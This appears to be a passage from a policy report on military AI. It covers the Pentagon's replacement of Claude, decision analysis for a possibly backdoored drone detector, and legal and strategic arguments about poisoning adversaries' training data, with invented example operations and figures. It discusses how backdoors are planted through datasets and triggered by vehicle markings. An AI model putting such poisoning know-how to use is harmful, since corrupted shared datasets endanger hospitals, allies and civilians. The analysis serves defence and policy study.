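The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude is the best public evidence on how long a large military organisation needs to replace a model it depends on. The removal followed a dispute over terms of use, not tampering. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

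Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" designation on February 27, 2026 and allowed six months for a handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). An order on March 6 required removal within 180 days, by September 2. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On September 10, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael estimated that the move was about 90% complete and said he expected the rest to finish that month.

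If he was right, the replacement took about seven months. Stan reports that Palantir's technology chief said in October that the replacement had not affected operations, but Palantir had an interest in saying so.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple, but Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described software changes inside the department as "excruciating". Each connection between Claude and other software had to be dealt with separately, and every replacement needed security approval. One contractor's chief executive estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven moved much faster, perhaps because it had priority.

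Some of Maven's prompts and workflows had been written with Claude's coding tool, and a source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Meanwhile, some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. In a real case of poisoning, engineers would also have to review any code the suspect model had written, because that code would remain after they removed the model.

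Users had to adapt as well. A defence official told Defense One (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a rival without that preparation would perform worse. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes and miss those of the new model. A ministry should retest its operators along with the replacement, using examples of the new model's errors.

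These seven months are only a rough guide to how long a response to poisoning would take. Some staff delayed because they preferred Claude or expected a settlement, and US forces reportedly kept using it in the conflict with Iran after the designation. A confirmed backdoor would probably overcome that reluctance, but it would also require work that the Pentagon didn't have to do, such as checking past outputs and warning everyone else who used the model. The example detector is far smaller than Claude, so retraining it might take days, although approving the new version and installing it on every drone could take longer.

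The legal dispute continued after the deadline. On September 25, 2026, the appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority interpreted the 2018 procurement law as not requiring a bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The California court that set aside the separate designation in August had found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, but the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in its own case. Defense News reports that Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

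### Keep, restrict or withdraw

Let p be the chance that a triggered failure occurs before the replacement is ready. If such a failure would cost 100 units and losing the system over the same period would cost 5, withdrawal is better when

100p > 5, so p > 5%

The ministry can estimate p by multiplying the chance that the detector inherited the backdoor by the chance that an enemy then uses it successfully. The chance of inheritance in the earlier fleet example was 40%, so p exceeds 5% when the chance of successful use exceeds 12.5%. The ministry would keep the detector in a quiet year, when the chance of successful use might be 2% (p = 0.8%), but withdraw it in a war, when that chance might be 50% (p = 20%).

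War also makes the detector more valuable. If troops depend on it for warning and losing it would do 30 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold rises to 30%, and keeping the detector is better even at p = 20%. The ministry therefore has to estimate both harms again when circumstances change.

It also has options between keeping the detector unchanged and grounding it. It could restrict the detector to mapping and routine surveillance, and bar its use in choosing targets. Or it could run a second detector on the same video and send every disagreement to an analyst. The table uses invented figures for both options. It assumes that the restriction causes a loss of 2 units, from reduced usefulness, and prevents 80% of triggered failures. The second detector causes a loss of 1.5 units and prevents 70% if it is independent, but only 10% if it shares the poisoned base model.

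| Expected cost in units | p = 1% | p = 4% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | **1.0** | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Independent second detector | 1.8 | **2.7** | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Restricted use | 2.2 | 2.8 | **4.0** | 8.0 |
| Suspension | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| Second detector with the same base | 2.4 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 28.5 |

On these figures, an independent second detector is best when p is between about 2% and 5%, restricted use between 5% and 15%, and suspension above that. The 5% threshold is correct only if the ministry must choose between full use and no use. A second detector with the same base model is never the best choice, however well it performs on ordinary pictures.

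Restriction takes more effort than the table suggests, because someone has to decide which uses are safe, tell every unit and check that they comply. When the Pentagon faced a similar choice over Claude, the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's every possible use, because doing so would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. Suspension is easier to enforce, which favours it for a system with many users and few records. A ministry should be able to manage restrictions on one detector with a known contractor.

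### False claims of poisoning

An opponent who can't poison a detector may still get it suspended by announcing that its base model is poisoned. The announcement takes almost no effort, and a ministry that suspends a sound system in response loses 5 units each time. No scan can prove the accusation false, because some backdoors escape every known test. The Claude case shows how disruptive a designation can be even when nobody alleges tampering.

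The ministry can ask how much a bare accusation should change its estimate. Suppose it put the chance of a compromised base model at 2% beforehand. Suppose also that someone would make such an accusation in half the cases where the model really was compromised, and in a tenth of the cases where it was sound. The chance of a compromise is now

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Multiplying by the 40% chance of inheritance and the wartime 50% chance of successful use gives p ≈ 1.9%, well below the level that justifies suspension. If the opponent makes such claims routinely, each one is even weaker evidence. But the ministry should keep investigating them, since a run of false claims could lead it to dismiss a true one.

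An accusation that comes with a working patch is harder to judge. Anyone can download the public image model, search for a patch that exploits its natural weaknesses, and present that patch as proof of a planted backdoor. Investigators can check the patch as they would one from a scanner. Whatever they find, the contractor should train the detector to resist it. If the weakness is natural, the ministry may then be able to keep the base model.

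An opponent could also plant a real but weak backdoor and let investigators find it, hoping that they will discard a whole family of useful systems. The ministry would therefore need to measure how often the backdoor works in each descendant, as well as confirm that it exists.

Hershkovitz recommends that agencies assume some poisoning will occur, write procedures for working under uncertainty, and test how analysts behave when outputs are plausible but unreliable. These tests should include a false claim that a component is compromised. If the ministry decides in advance what evidence justifies each restriction, an opponent will find it harder to provoke it into suspending a component hastily.

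### Whether to announce a discovery during a crisis

A public announcement reaches users the ministry doesn't know about, including the crop-survey company and anyone with a renamed copy. It may also discourage the attacker from relying on the backdoor. If the ministry stays silent and the news leaks, allies may conclude that it left them exposed.

But an announcement also tells an enemy which detectors are about to go out of service. An attacker who expects to lose the backdoor soon may use it at once. News of a compromise could also make leaders doubt their other forces, which would risk escalation.

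Accusing a particular state is even riskier. A government that had blamed a rival for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, before OpenAI confirmed its role, would have been wrong. A warning about a poisoned file needs to include a hash and a description of the failure, but it doesn't have to identify who was responsible.

During a crisis, the ministry should probably first warn allies and the publisher privately, then move its most important systems to a fallback, and then publish the compromised file's hash without attributing the attack. The delay before publication should be short, perhaps a few days, because more systems may be affected with every new download. The case for waiting is much weaker if the backdoor could injure civilians, for example through driving software built on the same model. Civilian users lose little from the delay if the backdoor responds only to a marking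 on military vehicles.

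## Deciding whether to poison an adversary's shared resources

A ministry that worries about its own detector may also have planners who want to poison an enemy's. Suppose a rival state's targeting drones use a vehicle detector trained on both restricted and public data. The planners have to judge whether poisoning that data would help in a war and what else it might damage, while a legal adviser decides whether the ministry is allowed to do it. The legal answer depends largely on who else uses the data and whether war has begun.

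### The case for poisoning

In a Lieber Institute article, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes poisoning adversaries' military AI. He claims only that corrupted data may make a Chinese or Russian model more likely to misidentify US vehicles in battle. Planting the data takes few resources compared with finding and removing it. Suspicion alone could help, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human decisions.

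The Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026) argues that to gain an advantage and deter war, US forces must counter an adversary's surveillance, command and targeting systems before fighting starts. The argument covers many methods, but it applies well to poisoning because the attacker has to act before the adversary trains the model.

Conti looks to Title 50 of the US Code for legal authority. It governs covert action, which is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the US role. The president must sign a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. An intelligence agency would lead, and the Pentagon would supply technical help. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a US statute, so lawyers would have more to check if the dataset were stored on an American company's servers.

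Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind a poisoning operation in peacetime, but would have planners follow its principles as policy. They would target models that serve military purposes and avoid those that support civilian infrastructure. They would design triggers to work only in defined military situations, and would proceed only if they expected a concrete military advantage.

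These safeguards are convincing for a dataset that only the adversary's forces use, and Conti's main example, a surveillance model that identifies military vehicles, could involve such a dataset. They are harder to apply to a public dataset. Conti also concedes that the United States is particularly exposed to retaliation because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, the adversary could blame the United States. Conti thinks protecting US troops justifies these risks under proper oversight, but doesn't offer a way to measure the risks.

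Supporters can also argue that rivals may not wait. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) cites evidence from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the UK AI Security Institute that adversaries' material is already in the training data of widely used models. However, as with the Pravda network, the presence of this material does not prove that it changed a model's behaviour.

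### The case for restraint

Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, agreed that making an enemy weapon misidentify its targets has obvious military value, and that the threat of such attacks might discourage adversaries from fielding dangerous AI weapons, but concluded that the benefits of attacking AI often do not outweigh the drawbacks. The United States is among the countries that gain most from AI, so it would lose much if attacks on AI became normal. Restraint might also win over the AI specialists whom security agencies want to recruit. Conti, by contrast, sees the international flow of AI students and researchers as an opening for covert operations, which could make laboratories suspicious of their foreign colleagues.

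Successfully poisoning a shared resource could leave the attacker's own developers less secure. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn warns against aggressive acts that would drive rival nations off American sharing platforms. When US sanctions forced GitHub to restrict access in some countries, China began building alternatives such as Gitee. If developers elsewhere started downloading from those sites, a rival government would have a new way to tamper with what they received.

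Lohn instead proposes an international dialogue about which shared resources to put off limits, starting with driving data. An agreed limit might deter some attacks and would make a strong response to a violation easier to justify. *Hacking AI* similarly argues for putting civilian systems and critical infrastructure off limits, even if states ignore any rule about military AI in wartime. It also concedes that norms alone will not solve the problem.

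The proposal has two weaknesses. Nobody can easily verify that a government has kept such a promise, because a poisoned picture seldom shows who altered it. A state could also train its weapons on protected driving data because its rivals had agreed to leave that data alone. An agreement would probably need a matching promise not to build weapons from the protected resources, which would be just as hard to check.

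Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data for military purposes could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. They also cite reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Poisoning those models' training data might hinder Iran, but it would also reach the companies, hospitals and American troops that use the same models.

Hoffman and Kim's brief for CSET recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and that it encourage China to take similar precautions. An Atlantic Council report on NATO argues that offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The two positions are compatible, since the risk depends on the target. A planner could reasonably rule out poisoning any data that might feed nuclear command or early-warning systems.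 Applying that rule to a shared dataset would require knowing which of the rival's models derive from it, and that information is secret.

### The law during a war

The main written rules on targeting are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Attackers may target only military objectives, which the Protocol defines as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage.

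Lawyers disagree about whether a dataset counts as an object under the law of armed conflict. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that data is not an object because it is intangible. Israel took the same view in 2020, but France had said in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects civilian content data, such as medical and bank records. Altering a civilian dataset may therefore be an attack on a civilian object in France's view, though it is not in itself one in Israel's.

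The disagreement over whether data is an object matters less for poisoning than it first appears. Samuel White's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) discusses the wartime rules, under which an operation may count as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm is delayed or indirect. Poisoning that would misdirect a weapon or a medical treatment could therefore be an attack whether or not data is an object. The definition matters most where poisoning degrades civilian software without injuring anyone or breaking anything.

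**Distinction.** Attackers must direct their operations at military objectives. White points out that modern datasets are mixed, reused and shared between civilian and military systems. If data can be an object, a dataset might become a military objective because an enemy uses it to build weapons, even if hospitals use it too. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in March 2026, similarly finds that shared data centres may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances, subject to the other rules on attack.

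Unlike a data centre, which stands in one place, a dataset may exist in thousands of copies. Altering only the enemy's copy would affect only the systems built from it, but altering the public source would affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The Protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Altering a public source during a war would probably break that rule if it amounted to an attack.

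**Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Conti's narrow trigger would reduce that harm, because a hospital's software would never process an image of a marked tank. But the poisoning could still make that software less accurate on ordinary inputs. The planner must also consider what the deceived weapon will do. A backdoor that makes an enemy drone identify a bus as a tank would put civilians at much greater risk than one that makes it overlook a tank.

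**Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to avoid civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that the harm would be excessive. A planner who poisons a shared dataset cannot accurately predict the effects beforehand, and nobody can recall the dataset from people who have already trained models on it.

A planner who considers poisoning a popular public dataset has every reason to expect that some hospitals use it, even though the planner may be unable to name them. This weakens the defence that only expected harm counts under the law, which is fair when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

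The defending state has duties as well. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) notes that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. The same reasoning suggests that armed forces should keep weapons data separate from civilian resources where they can. But the attacker would still be bound by its own obligations if the defender failed to do so.

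**Deception.** Camouflage and decoys are lawful. The Protocol forbids perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian or to have some other protected status. A backdoor that makes a detector overlook a tank resembles camouflage, but one that makes it label an armed vehicle an ambulance comes much closer to perfidy if the crew uses the disguise to attack. The law is unsettled on whether deceiving software counts as deceiving an adversary, so a legal adviser would do well to insist on a backdoor that hides vehicles rather than one that disguises them as protected.

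### The law before a war

Poisoning works best before a war, when the rules are much less clear than during one. American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen asked in *Attacking Big Data* (Articles of War, 2024) whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. They say they do not advocate doing so.

They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the United Nations Charter generally prohibits. But China's development of AI is not an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotage as self-defence. That development is also not usually an unlawful intervention, to which the United States might have been allowed to respond with countermeasures. The operation would therefore have to be lawful in its own right.

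The poisoning would then have to comply with the rule against intervention, which prohibits a state from using coercion against another state's reserved domain, the matters that each state may decide for itself. According to Corn and Jensen, whether an act is coercive depends on what the attacker means to achieve. Corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the matter falls within the reserved domain. There is little state practice to settle either point.

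It is hard to say that a secret backdoor forces the victim to choose anything, because the attacker makes no demand. But deciding how to equip its armed forces is plausibly within a state's reserved domain, and a backdoor could deprive it of defences it had chosen. A cautious adviser would treat it as an open question whether planting one is prohibited intervention.

Poisoning a public dataset could also violate the sovereignty of a state that has no part in the dispute, because the dataset's servers may be in a third country. France and some other governments hold that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even without coercion, while Britain does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace.

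Corn and Jensen mention a Cold War precedent, the Farewell Dossier, in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software containing a hidden fault. They link the software to a pipeline explosion, though accounts of the explosion remain disputed. Planting the fault resembled backdooring a model, but the software was meant for a particular adversary, so the case offers little guidance on altering a resource that people around the world download.

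Poisoning carried out in peacetime may not cause harm until a later war. White argues that such harm does not make the law of armed conflict, which applies once a conflict exists, apply retrospectively to the poisoning. Human rights law might cover some foreseeable harm to civilians, but it deals mainly with individuals, and governments dispute how far it applies outside their own territory.

White would look to the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war that protects people under humanitarian principles in cases the treaties do not cover. Applied to poisoning, this would mean asking whether the harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems were, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The orthodox objection is that the clause has no force outside the law of war. White acknowledges this objection and accepts that the clause provides no detailed rules and does not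 solve the problems of attribution or enforcement.

The gap may be smaller for a backdoor than for other poisoning. To use a backdoor, a state must paint the trigger on its vehicles and send them into battle, and the law of armed conflict applies to that decision as usual. The gap matters more for effects that need no further act, such as a lasting drop in the accuracy of hospital software.

### What governments have said

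The international text from 2025–2026 that bears most directly on backdoors is the final report of a United Nations working group on the security of information technology. Member states adopted the report by consensus in July 2025, reaffirming a set of norms from 2015. Under one norm, states should protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. A backdoor in a public base model fits that description closely. Under another, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. Both norms are voluntary, so a government that ignored them would face political criticism more than legal liability.

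In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, in resolution 79/239, that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which would include collecting data and training models. But the resolution refers to matters that international law already governs, so it does not extend the law of armed conflict to peacetime sabotage.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published more practical guidance in May on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. It helps defenders but does not cover when a planner could lawfully poison somebody else's data.

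The closest recent wartime practice is the Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions they raise. The attacks may show how governments define a military objective when the target holds data. They are weaker evidence about attacks on data itself, because a missile causes physical damage, which everyone agrees the law covers.

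### Two invented operations

Suppose the planner proposes two ways of planting the same backdoor, which would make the rival's drones overlook tanks with a certain marking.

The first operation would alter a closed dataset of thermal images that only the rival's armed forces use. The second would alter a public dataset of photographs on which companies train base models. The rival's contractor may use one of those models. The models are also used in 180 civilian systems (including hospital X-ray software), 15 allied military systems and five of the attacker's own military systems. The figures below are invented.

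| | Closed military dataset | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of planting the data | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that the target depends on it | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that the backdoor survives training | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that the target carries the backdoor | 21% | 18% |
| Expected civilian systems affected | 0 | 65 |
| Expected allied systems affected | 0 | 5 |
| Expected systems of the attacker's own affected | 0 | 2 |

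The public dataset is much easier to reach, but poisoning it would give the planner about the same chance of affecting the target while causing about 72 unintended compromises.

Most of the 65 civilian systems would never encounter a marked tank. Even so, suppose that 20 of them read X-rays, that each reads 100,000 a year, and that the poisoned data lowers their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The result would be

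20 × 100,000 × 0.001 = 2,000

extra wrong readings a year. The true number might be zero, because hospital developers fine-tune on their own scans and may remove the effect. Doctors would be unlikely to notice any errors it did cause, since, as INSS puts it in the summary of Hershkovitz's report, users may never see the original manipulation.

The trigger is on the attacker's own tanks, so the attacker's drones would encounter it in every exercise and might lose track of friendly vehicles. The ministry could quietly rebuild its two affected detectors, but it would have to decide whether to warn its allies. Warning them would increase the risk of a leak, but otherwise allied troops would still have detectors that the ministry knew might be faulty.

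| | Closed military dataset | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Law in wartime | Probably lawful with a narrow trigger and no expected civilian harm | Probably unlawful if it counts as an attack, because the attacker cannot limit the effects |
| Law in peacetime | Unsettled, mainly because of the rule against intervention | Also unsettled, with possible claims by the state that hosts the data |
| Practical obstacle | Access is difficult and dangerous | Access is easy, but reaching the right target is largely luck |
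| If the ministry changes its mind | It can stop using the marking | It can stop using the marking, but any side effects remain |
| Overall judgment | Worth considering in a war, if the data has no link to nuclear systems | Refuse |

The legal and practical answers differ in two cases. In wartime, the adviser might approve the closed operation, but the planner should still reject it if the same pictures could help train the rival's missile-warning software. In peacetime, the adviser might find no clear rule against the public operation, even though it is much worse than the closed one. The ministry therefore needs its own policy against poisoning public resources and should not wait for a treaty.

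The ministry also has a less harmful option in adversarial patterns, which White distinguishes from poisoning. They can work like camouflage and leave the enemy's training data alone. Lohn's *Hacking AI* describes how an attacker who recovered a crashed drone could use its model to design camouflage against similar drones. Such a pattern may fail in bad weather or after the enemy retrains its detector, but the ministry can test it on the captured model first and paint over it if it causes trouble.
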